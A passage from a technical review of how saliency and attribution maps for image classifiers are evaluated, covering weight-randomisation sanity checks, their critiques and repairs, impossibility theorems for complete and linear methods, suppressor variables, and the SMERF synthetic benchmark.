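where $\phi$ is the trained lower part, $g$ is the upper part and $\theta_R$ are the random weights. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, and this makes the two maps more similar. Only a less faithful method, for example one that adds noise there, could make them differ more.

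Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it five times, with different random numbers each time. The LRP maps still marked facial features and a hat, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball, flagstick and hole. The surface of a lake, skin and grass scored low both before and after randomisation. A map of what activated layer 12, computed without reference to any class, showed a similar pattern. Layer 12 therefore responds to the ball, the flagstick and the hole together, so any preference for one of them would have to come from the layers above.

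A second theorem explains why strongly activated regions remain prominent. A neuron with random weights adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a random number with mean zero. Suppose every activation in a strong group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a weak group $X_S$. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

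$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

where $|X_L|$ and $|X_S|$ are the sizes of the groups. With $K=10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. If the weak activations are 100 times as numerous, it rises to 25%. Using activations from three trained networks, Binder and colleagues estimated that the probabilities are fairly low in practice. The theorem covers a single neuron, and they rely on example maps to argue that whole networks behave the same way.

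Skip connections preserve even more. Networks of the ResNet family use them to add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on three photographs remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should hardly change if the network's predictions have hardly changed.

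They then used LRP to divide the map for one randomised layer into the part that had travelled through the skip connection and the part that had travelled through the layer's weights. The skip part stayed practically the same. The other part changed a great deal, but it was too weak to affect the total much. They describe this with a local approximation,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

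in which randomisation changes only $A$. An attribution method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms must keep the explanation of $B$.

Binder and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing maps only at pixels where the trained lower layers respond, and by leaving out what passes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be generally applicable.

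These arguments apply while part of the network still has its trained weights. They don't explain why Adebayo and colleagues found Guided Backpropagation maps unchanged after every layer had been randomised.

### The task affects the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation that also covers fully random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network must rely on the digit, and a random network that responds to the image at all may respond mainly to the digit. Accurate maps of the two networks could look almost the same, so their similarity wouldn't show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that something similar happens on ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre.

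They describe the problem with a causal graph, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

```
              T  task
            /         \
           v           v
  M  model type       X  image
           \           /
            v         v
         S  attribution map
```

$M$ records whether the network is trained or random. The map $S$ depends on the network and on the image. The task $T$ determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines what kinds of image the experimenter uses. The test is meant to measure the effect of $M$ on $S$, but a second path, $M\leftarrow T\rightarrow X\rightarrow S$, connects them through the task. Statisticians call this confounding. The standard remedy is to compare trained and random networks separately for each task and then average:

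$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the probability is of task $t$ given the image $x$. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit. An edge detector fails even the wider version, because its map is the same for every network and task.

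Yona and Greenfeld first changed the task but kept an ordinary digit as the test image. They deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For a whole digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's. When the task is to name the digit, the maps of the trained and random networks are nearly the same.

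They then built tasks in which images contain several objects but only one determines the label. In the MNIST version, they added a random rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image. One network learned to tell these three cases apart, and another learned to name the digit. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.99, which requires them to use the relevant object and ignore the other. In the example maps, Guided Backpropagation and Gradient highlight the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps also look different from those of a random network.

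For the photographic version, Yona and Greenfeld used TinyImageNet, a collection of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They chose ten classes and divided them into two groups:

| Determines the label | Has no effect on the label |
|---|---|
| acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream, gondola | wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone, baboon |

Each composite image combines one picture from each group, in random positions. If the image shows an espresso and a baboon, the correct label is "espresso". After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet reached a test accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing among the five labels.

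The maps of the fine-tuned network give positive scores only to the espresso, with either attribution method. The maps of a random ResNet18 and of the ImageNet network before fine-tuning give positive scores to both pictures. The comparison with the ImageNet network is more informative because that network could already recognise objects in photographs and lacked only the rule about which picture counts, so the change in the maps reflects the rule.

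This is direct evidence that a method can fail Adebayo and colleagues' test and still mark the relevant object among several. But the evidence is limited to example maps for two methods. Yona and Greenfeld did not calculate attribution mass, pointing-game rate or any other score over a set of images, so their paper doesn't show how often either method finds the right object. The ResNet18 also mislabelled nearly a quarter of the test pairs, and for those it may not have relied on the relevant picture. Yona and Greenfeld changed the network, but they did not test for the defect that Fong and colleagues describe, in which a method returns the same map for different outputs of one network.

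They conclude that a carefully performed test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods, because both of their methods pass it. They recommend comparing methods on particular tasks with a known answer. They don't claim that Guided Backpropagation is a good method, or that methods which ignore the network are acceptable.

The results for object detectors varied with the model and the task, and other results do too. Binder and colleagues cite Kokhlikyan and colleagues' finding that the same attribution method can perform very differently when either one changes.

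### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the parameter test instead of replacing it. Early versions of both appeared in their workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

The Smooth test reduces noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes a map $e_i$ from the trained network and a map $\hat e_i$ from the randomised one each time, and measures the similarity $\rho$ of the two averages:

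$$q=\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\right)$$

It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers don't keep passing on the features they learned. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N=50$ because larger values made little difference to the results.

On ImageNet, smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, so they did worse. It barely affected Guided Backpropagation and LRP with only positive contributions. Binder and colleagues' noise argument predicts this pattern, but the differences between methods shrank only slightly. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Smoothing with at least 50 noisy copies didn't remove most of the difference that Adebayo and colleagues had found, so noise of this kind probably accounts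 for only part of it.

For the plain Gradient method, averaging the maps of noisy copies is the same calculation as SmoothGrad. The repaired test therefore evaluates SmoothGrad instead of Gradient, and users of unsmoothed Gradient maps still see the noise.

The Efficient test drops the comparison of pixels. It sorts the scores in a map into $B$ bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly:

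$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the map $\hat e$ of a fully random network:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

In an invented example, 70% of the trained network's scores fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the other three, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's scores spread evenly over the four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47. A method that drew every map from the same random distribution would have a $q$ of about zero, so noise alone no longer gives a good result.

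Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten attribution methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps with as much entropy as a completely random one, even when the whole network was random. They conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms. This conclusion assumes that an ideal map becomes as disordered as the network's output. However, they acknowledge that a network is far more complex than any map of it, which makes the shortfall unsurprising.

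The Efficient test has a more basic limitation for finding objects, because a histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If randomisation moved all of a map's scores from one object to another of the same size and shape, the entropy would stay the same and $q$ would be zero. The test would also count it as a success if the scores became more varied but stayed on the same object.

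### How researchers use the test in 2025 and 2026

The parameter test remains a standard measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it under fidelity, its term for faithfulness. The review describes versions that randomise all the weights at once, one layer at a time, from the top down or from the bottom up. Two papers that report a pass may therefore have used quite different versions of the test.

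*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a different version of the randomisation test alongside its localisation scores. The test randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after randomisation. This treats a map and its negative as identical, which avoids the problem that Sixt and colleagues found with the last layer, but unrelated noise would still get the best possible score. The experiment used 32 photographs of pets and one random seed.

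*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the randomisation test only to check whether its method, SEAMS, is simply detecting edges. SEAMS searches for a set of pixels sufficient for the model, and its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps of trained and fully random networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected had an IoU of only 0.04. An edge detector would have returned identical maps for both networks, so the experiment rules out edge detection as the explanation. It doesn't test whether the regions from the trained network are the right ones.

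*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a classifier for medical images that produces its own attribution map, shows how much the choice of similarity measure still matters. The maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

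Smooth maps without negative scores easily produce such a conflict. For example, a map with the scores 5, 4, 4, 4 and another with 4, 4, 4, 5 have a cosine similarity of 72/73, or about 0.99, because all the scores are nearly equal. Yet the highest score has moved from one end to the other, so a person looking for the most important object would reach a different answer from each map.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a control for methods that multiply by the input. It applies Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting model and repeats the randomisation with five seeds. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, and also compares each kind of map with the input data. If both kinds resemble the input, that could explain why they resemble each other. *GNN-VIEW* reports that Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input both do well in its tests, and that Integrated Gradients' results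 are stable across predictions.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) changes what the test compares. It represents the backward calculation of Gradient or LRP as a probability distribution over paths through the network. The attribution map records only how much weight arrives at each pixel. The paper compares the paths themselves, using the Hellinger distance between two distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$:

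$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. For example, suppose two paths lead to the same pixel. A trained network sends 90% of the weight along the left path and 10% along the right, and a random network does the reverse. The pixel gets the same score in both maps, but $H$ is 0.63.

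In the experiments, $H$ rose as soon as the top layer was randomised and then stayed near its value for fully random networks. The maps changed less. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the LRP alpha-beta map of a fully random network still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the trained network's map. Across images, the distance between the paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19.

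The paper treats the new measure as a complement and accepts that the maps still fail. The paths show that the backward calculation depends on the weights, but this information is lost when the method reduces all the paths to one score per pixel. Someone who wants to know which object the network used sees only those scores.

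## What theory says a pass can guarantee

An attribution method can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong place in every image. To prove this, we can invent a method that calculates the ordinary gradient map and then flips it from left to right, without flipping the image. If $g(\theta,x)$ is the gradient map of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$, and $\pi$ is the flip, the new method returns $\pi(g(\theta,x))$.

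Write $\theta'$ for the random weights in the parameter randomisation test. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ depends on which two scores are paired at each pixel, but not on where the pixel is. The flip moves both scores of a pair to the same new position, so

$$\rho\big(\pi(g(\theta,x)),\ \pi(g(\theta',x))\big)=\rho\big(g(\theta,x),\ g(\theta',x)\big)$$

and the flipped method passes whenever Gradient passes. Here is a row of four pixels, again with invented scores:

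```
                    Gradient     Flipped gradient
Trained network     9 1 4 2      2 4 1 9
Random network      3 5 8 1      1 8 5 3
Rank correlation       0            0
```

Both methods get a perfect result, but flipping moves the trained network's highest score from the first pixel to the last. If the relevant object is on the left and an irrelevant one is on the right, the flipped method attributes the output to the irrelevant one.

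The same argument applies to any fixed rearrangement of the pixels, with or without signs, and to the label randomisation test, which compares two maps of the same image in the same way. SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours, so scattering the pixels would change it, but a flip keeps neighbours together and does not change it.

Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests in a way that fits this limit. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. Users can reject a method for a task if one of its invariances is incompatible with that task. The tests look for two such invariances, and passing them is no reason to trust where a method places its scores.

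### Three rules for objects that interact

The flipped map is wrong by design, but established methods can also credit an object that the network ignored, even when the software calculates every score exactly. Three small networks show how this happens. Each input is 1 if its object is present and 0 if it is absent. All the objects are present, and the baseline is an empty scene.

The first two are ReLU versions of the earlier toy networks for "both objects present" and "either object present":

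$$f_{\text{AND}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad f_{\text{OR}}=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

Their scores are the same as before. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The AND output stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises, while the OR output rises for the first half and then stays at 1. In both cases, the gradient for each object is 1 along half of the path, so each object gets a score of ½.

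The third network follows a conditional rule. It reads object $a$ if the condition $c$ is present, and object $b$ otherwise:

$$f=c\cdot a+(1-c)\cdot b$$

Kim and colleagues describe this rule for photographs of baseball, where $c$ is the hitter, $a$ is the glove and $b$ is the bat. When all three are present, the network uses the glove, and the partial derivatives are $a-b=0$ for the hitter, $c=1$ for the glove and $1-c=0$ for the bat. On the path used by Integrated Gradients, all three inputs have the same value $t$, so the derivatives are 0 for the hitter, $t$ for the glove and $1-t$ for the bat. Their averages over the path are 0, ½ and ½.

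| Rule, with all objects present | Gradient | Occlusion of one object | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, scores for $a,b$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| OR, scores for $a,b$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Conditional, scores for $c,a,b$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula give the bat as much credit as the glove, although the network's output did not depend on the bat in this image. For Integrated Gradients, the bat's credit comes from points on the path where the hitter is only partly present, so the output partly depends on the bat. For the Shapley formula, it comes from combinations without the hitter. The hitter gets no credit, because adding it to a scene with only the glove raises the output by 1, adding it to a scene with only the bat lowers the output by 1, and these two contributions cancel.

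A network with random weights would not follow any of these rules, so its maps would generally be different. Methods that produce each of the table's columns could therefore all pass the test, so passing gives no reason to prefer one column to another.

### What counts as the correct region

Whether the bat's attribution of ½ is an error depends on which change to the scene is meant. Removing a single object from the full scene changes the output only if that object is the glove. But when each object is shown alone, the output is 1 for the bat and 0 for the glove or the hitter, so the bat is the only object sufficient by itself, even though the network did not use it in the full scene.

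The hitter is harder to classify. Removing it from the full scene has no effect, because the network then reads the bat, which is also present. But if the bat is already gone, removing the hitter lowers the output from 1 to 0. The hitter determines which object the network reads, so it affects the output only in scenes where the glove and the bat would give different answers. The OR rule raises a similar problem, because removing either object alone has no effect but removing both changes the output.

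Even someone who knows the network's decision rule completely must choose a counterfactual, an imagined change to the scene, before drawing the ground-truth region. When only one object is relevant and there are no interactions, the usual counterfactuals give the same region.

There is also a choice of what to put in place of a removed object. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options for Shapley values:

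$$v_{\text{ref}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of kept features and $\bar S$ is the set of removed features. The first replaces the removed features with values from one baseline, and the second averages over many baselines. The third averages over images in which the kept features have their current values, so it replaces the removed features with values that usually occur alongside the kept ones.

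Suppose a network computes $f=a$ and does not use $b$, but half of all images contain both objects and the rest contain neither. When both are present, the second option gives $a$ a score of ½ and $b$ a score of 0. The third gives each of them ¼, even though the network does not use $b$, because the presence of $b$ guarantees that $a$ is present. Sarpong and Commey note that the second and third options agree only when the features are independent, which objects in photographs seldom are. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

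In some images, the output depends partly on the absence of an object, which leaves no pixels to highlight. The conditional network outputs 1 for a scene with only a bat, but it would output 0 if a hitter were there too. Integrated Gradients with an empty baseline always gives an absent object a score of 0, because the object's input equals the baseline. The gradient for the hitter is −1 in this scene, but only because the toy network has a separate input for the hitter. In a photograph, the score would have to go to the grass or sky where a hitter might have stood.

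### Complete and linear methods

The table also shows that Integrated Gradients gives AND and OR the same scores, ½ and ½, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether removing one object would change the output completely or not at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable for a large group of methods.

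The group consists of the methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it did for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may be a distribution $\mu$ of images instead of a single image. The scores must then add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$, where the second term is the model's average output over the baselines. Linear here means that when the model is a sum $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, with one function for each feature, feature $j$ gets the score it would have if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based methods, have both properties.

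For a model that is such a sum, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

$$R_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula contains the function's value at the image and its average over the baselines, but not its slope near the image. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and a baseline of 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature increases from 0 to 1. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 1. The feature scores 1 in both models, although increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output. Similarly, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that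 an eligibility criterion had no effect.

The general result is about a hypothesis test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the image, for example "the output is sensitive to this feature" and "it is not". The test has to work for every model in the class, so its specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis holds, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the second holds. Suppose two models get the same scores but satisfy different hypotheses, as AND and OR do for Integrated Gradients. The user then rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models. Specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the scores.

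The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and some of the baselines lie outside the interval that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to continue the behaviour near the image in many piecewise linear ways. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user cannot generally do better than guess between any two model behaviours. Asking only about tiny changes doesn't help with complete and linear methods, because their scores still depend on what the model does near the baseline. The plain gradient does show how the model responds to infinitesimal changes.

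An earlier experiment in *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows the influence of distant behaviour directly. It used functions of two pixels that output 1 when both pixels have the value 127. At every other point of a 20-by-20 grid, the output was a random number below 0.5, with smooth interpolation between points. Both pixels are equally important near the peak. Gradient gives both of them 0 because the slope at a peak is zero. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them 0 as well, depending on the random values along its path from the baseline.

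Kapishnikov and colleagues respond by adding up the scores over regions, which they found more reliable than the scores of single pixels. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Integrated Gradients scores for the class "cat" had a positive sum inside the cat's box and a negative sum inside the dog's. This result is encouraging for images with several objects, but it comes from one photograph. Adding up pixels also cannot fix the problem in the conditional example, where each input already stands for a whole object. Kapishnikov and colleagues also propose their own sanity check, which requires a feature to get credit for at least a small share of the change caused by removing it. Integrated Gradients passes this check on the conditional rule because the check detects only features that get too little credit, not those that get too much.

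The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the maps mislead for networks that people train. They partly address this by calculating error rates over randomly drawn polynomials and running experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, where the methods could also fail on average. The theorem also doesn't apply if the baseline is black and the question is what happens when a feature turns black, because the baseline then lies inside the interval and the first condition isn't met. In that case, the score is exactly right for a model that is a sum of separate functions, but AND and OR show that this no longer holds when objects interact.

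Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is broader than the theorem, which does not cover Gradient or occlusion because neither is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For a scene with three objects, eight queries would cover every combination of present and absent objects and reveal the whole conditional rule, provided that removing objects leaves no traces that affect the network.

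*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated, and it includes a computer-checked version of the proof. The argument starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. One trained network may use the hitter and another the glove, so a ranking shared by both must be wrong about at least one. This matters less for locating objects, because the ground-truth region is specific to one network.

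### Objects that help without predicting the label

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, which applies even to simple linear models. The paper counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. A suppressor variable has no such association, but a model can use it to remove noise from another feature.

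In their basic example, the label is $z$, which is either 1 or −1. One feature measures the label plus a disturbance $\eta$, and the other measures only the disturbance:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=z$$

In an invented example, a network has to tell whether a box is painted light or dark under varying lighting, and a grey card stands next to the box. The box's brightness $x_1$ depends on its paint and the lighting, while the card's brightness $x_2$ depends only on the lighting. The card alone gives no information about the paint, but subtracting its brightness from the box's gives a perfect answer. For a dark box ($z=-1$) in strong lighting ($\eta=1.2$), the network receives $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=1.2$ and correctly returns −1. If the card's brightness is set to zero, the network returns 0.2 and misclassifies the box as light.

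Gradient gives the card a score of −1. Wilming and colleagues then work out a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier has the weights

$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(cs_1/s_2)^2}}$$

so its gradient for the suppressor is non-zero whenever the noise is correlated. Pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures the loss in accuracy, gives the suppressor a score of $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. Shuffling the feature's values between images gives twice that. The pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives the suppressor zero. In the general case this covariance is $\alpha cs_1s_2-\alpha cs_1s_2=0$.

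In simulations with images of this kind, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LRP, SHAP and several other methods also failed to reject suppressors. It notes that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a score that cannot distinguish suppressors from other features cannot support conclusions about causes, because changing a suppressor changes the model's output but not the real outcome.

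The maps may still be right about the model. The network depends on the grey card, and covering the card can reverse the network's output, so the card belongs to the ground-truth region as the term is used here for attribution maps, even though it carries no information about the label. The baseball bat is associated with the label, but the network ignores it. A developer who wants to know what the network will do needs a map that includes the card. Even a perfectly faithful map would mislead a scientist who wants to learn from the network which objects predict the outcome, because it would include the card.

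### Why some backward rules lose the class

According to theory, several methods that change the backward pass can produce maps that lose most of the information about which output they are supposed to explain. This makes the maps unsuitable for choosing between objects.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed Guided Backpropagation on a network with one convolutional layer, ReLU units and a final layer that produces the class scores, all with random Gaussian weights. They proved that with enough filters the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is computed for. The gradient map of the same network is approximately random noise.

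The reason is easiest to see for a patch of two pixels, drawn as an arrow pointing right. Each filter is also an arrow, and its ReLU unit is on only if the filter points within 90° of the patch. Suppose three units are on, with filters at 0°, 45° and −45° to the patch, and the final layer gives them the weights 1, −1 and 1. The gradient is the weighted sum of these arrows, $(1,-1.41)$, which points 55° away from the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weight and gets $(1.71,-0.71)$, which is only 22.5° away. With many filters, the positive and negative terms in the gradient tend to cancel and leave noise. In Guided Backpropagation, all the remaining arrows point within 90° of the patch and their sideways parts cancel, so the sum points towards the patch, and repeating this for every patch reproduces the image.

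Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters, if each covers 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels. Small filters are essential. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced the picture less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

For trained networks, the argument is less rigorous. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so the map reproduces only the image patches that activate them. In VGG-16, the neurons of the first fully connected layer also have similar weights and produce almost the same map, so the choice of class makes little difference. Measurements on 10,000 ImageNet photographs support this: maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with Guided Backpropagation than with Gradient. When a slight alteration made VGG-16 classify a panda as a "busby", the gradient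 map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

In a scene with several objects, this account predicts that the map will show every object whose patterns get through the convolutional layers, whether or not the class score depends on that object. The account is also consistent with Yona and Greenfeld's result, in which Guided Backpropagation marked only the relevant picture, because training on that task may have made the convolutional layers stop responding to the other picture.

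The theory allows the map to change when the early layers are randomised, because their trained filters determine which patches get through. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backpropagation maps didn't change even then, which Sixt and colleagues traced to a bug in the original code. With their own code, the maps still didn't change when the later layers, which combine features into a class score, were randomised.

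Sixt and colleagues' explanation for LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ was that a long product of matrices without negative entries sends every vector in nearly the same direction. Their theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Each multiplication mixes the columns with positive weights, so the cone between them shrinks. As an invented example, let two numbers be the scores of two objects, and let every layer pass back

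$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Class A starts with all its score on the first object, and class B starts with all its score on the second. After one layer, the first object has 0.75 of class A's score and 0.25 of class B's. After five layers, it has 0.516 and 0.484, and after ten, the two classes' maps are practically identical.

The theorem describes an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in real networks. They replaced the scores at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, although convergence was weaker for LRP with large $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on VGG-16. DeepLIFT's results did not converge, because it lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When they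 removed this interaction, its results converged too, as expected from the theory. They suggest that the problem went largely unnoticed because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show a single class of object per image.

One proposed repair uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting maps do change under randomisation. Sixt and colleagues object that the later layers can then only strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, not change the details inside them, and that the repair doesn't work on ResNet-50. Strengthening or weakening whole areas might be enough to separate objects that stand apart. Another repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the target class. This makes the result more specific to the class, but the two maps still converge.

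Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend these methods by arguing that the maps show which information from the input the network used, not how important it was. They extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to other backward rules and to any random weights that favour no direction. They also argue that the methods can respond to changes in the later layers. Randomising those layers preserves the process that makes the map resemble the input, whereas removing most of their connections destroys it. When they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to the fully connected layers and one row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content.

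This experiment counts against the claim that no change to the later layers can affect the maps. It gives less support to the new interpretation, because cutting almost every connection is an extreme change. A network can switch its decision from one object to another with all its connections in place, and the experiment does not test whether the map would then change too. Zheng and colleagues accept that randomisation can change the network's decisions while the maps stay almost the same. If a map shows information that reached the later layers, it may include an object that those layers then did not use.

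## Synthetic images with a designed decision rule

Theoretical results show that a method can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong object, but not how often the methods in use do so. Measuring that requires networks for which the experimenter knows the relevant objects in advance. Kim and colleagues made such networks with SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework). They chose a decision rule, generated images labelled according to it, trained a network on them, and checked that the network followed the rule. They then scored attribution maps against the objects in the rule.

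### Three objects and seven rules

The images, called TextBox, measure 64 by 64 pixels and have a black background. Each contains up to three white objects, placed at random without overlapping: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. In the baseball example, the letter B stands for the bat, the large box for the glove and the small box for the hitter. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3×2×2 = 12 combinations that Kim and colleagues call buckets.

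Two of their seven rules depend on one object, and they call these simple. The five complex rules involve several objects.

| Rule | The label is 1 if | Buckets with a label | Buckets with both relevant and irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | the large box is present | 12 | 5 |
| Letter | the letter is B | 8 | 6 |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | 12 | 2 |
| Conditional 1 | with a small box: the large box is present; without one: the letter is B | 10 | 6 |
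| Conditional 2 | with a large box: the small box is present; without one: the letter is B | 10 | 6 |
| Conditional 3 | with a small box: the letter is B; without one: the large box is present | 10 | 4 |
| Conditional 4 | with a large box: the letter is B; without one: the small box is present | 10 | 4 |

Conditional 1 is the baseball rule. Some buckets have no label because a rule that depends on the letter is undefined when the letter is missing. The training data included no images from those buckets.

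The simple rules needed 2,000 training images per bucket, and the conditional rules needed 15,000. Under the both-boxes rule, only three of the twelve buckets have the label 1, so Kim and colleagues drew 6,000 images from each of those and 2,000 from each of the others, for a total of 18,000 per label. The complex rules also needed a larger network, with four convolutional layers instead of three, because smaller networks did not reach near-perfect accuracy.

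### How accuracy verifies the rule

A network can have high accuracy over all images together without having learned the rule. Under the both-boxes rule, a network that detected only the large box would be right in nine of the twelve buckets. Testing each bucket separately would show that it is wrong on every image with a large box and no small one.

Take an image with both boxes and the letter A. The other buckets show what happens when one thing in the image changes:

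| Image | Correct label | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes and an A | 1 | 0.968 |
| The same with a B instead of the A | 1 | 0.976 |
| The same without the letter | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same without the small box | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same without the large box | 0 | 1.00 |

Removing either box changes the answer, but removing or replacing the letter almost never does. The ground-truth region is therefore the two boxes, and an attribution map should not highlight the letter.

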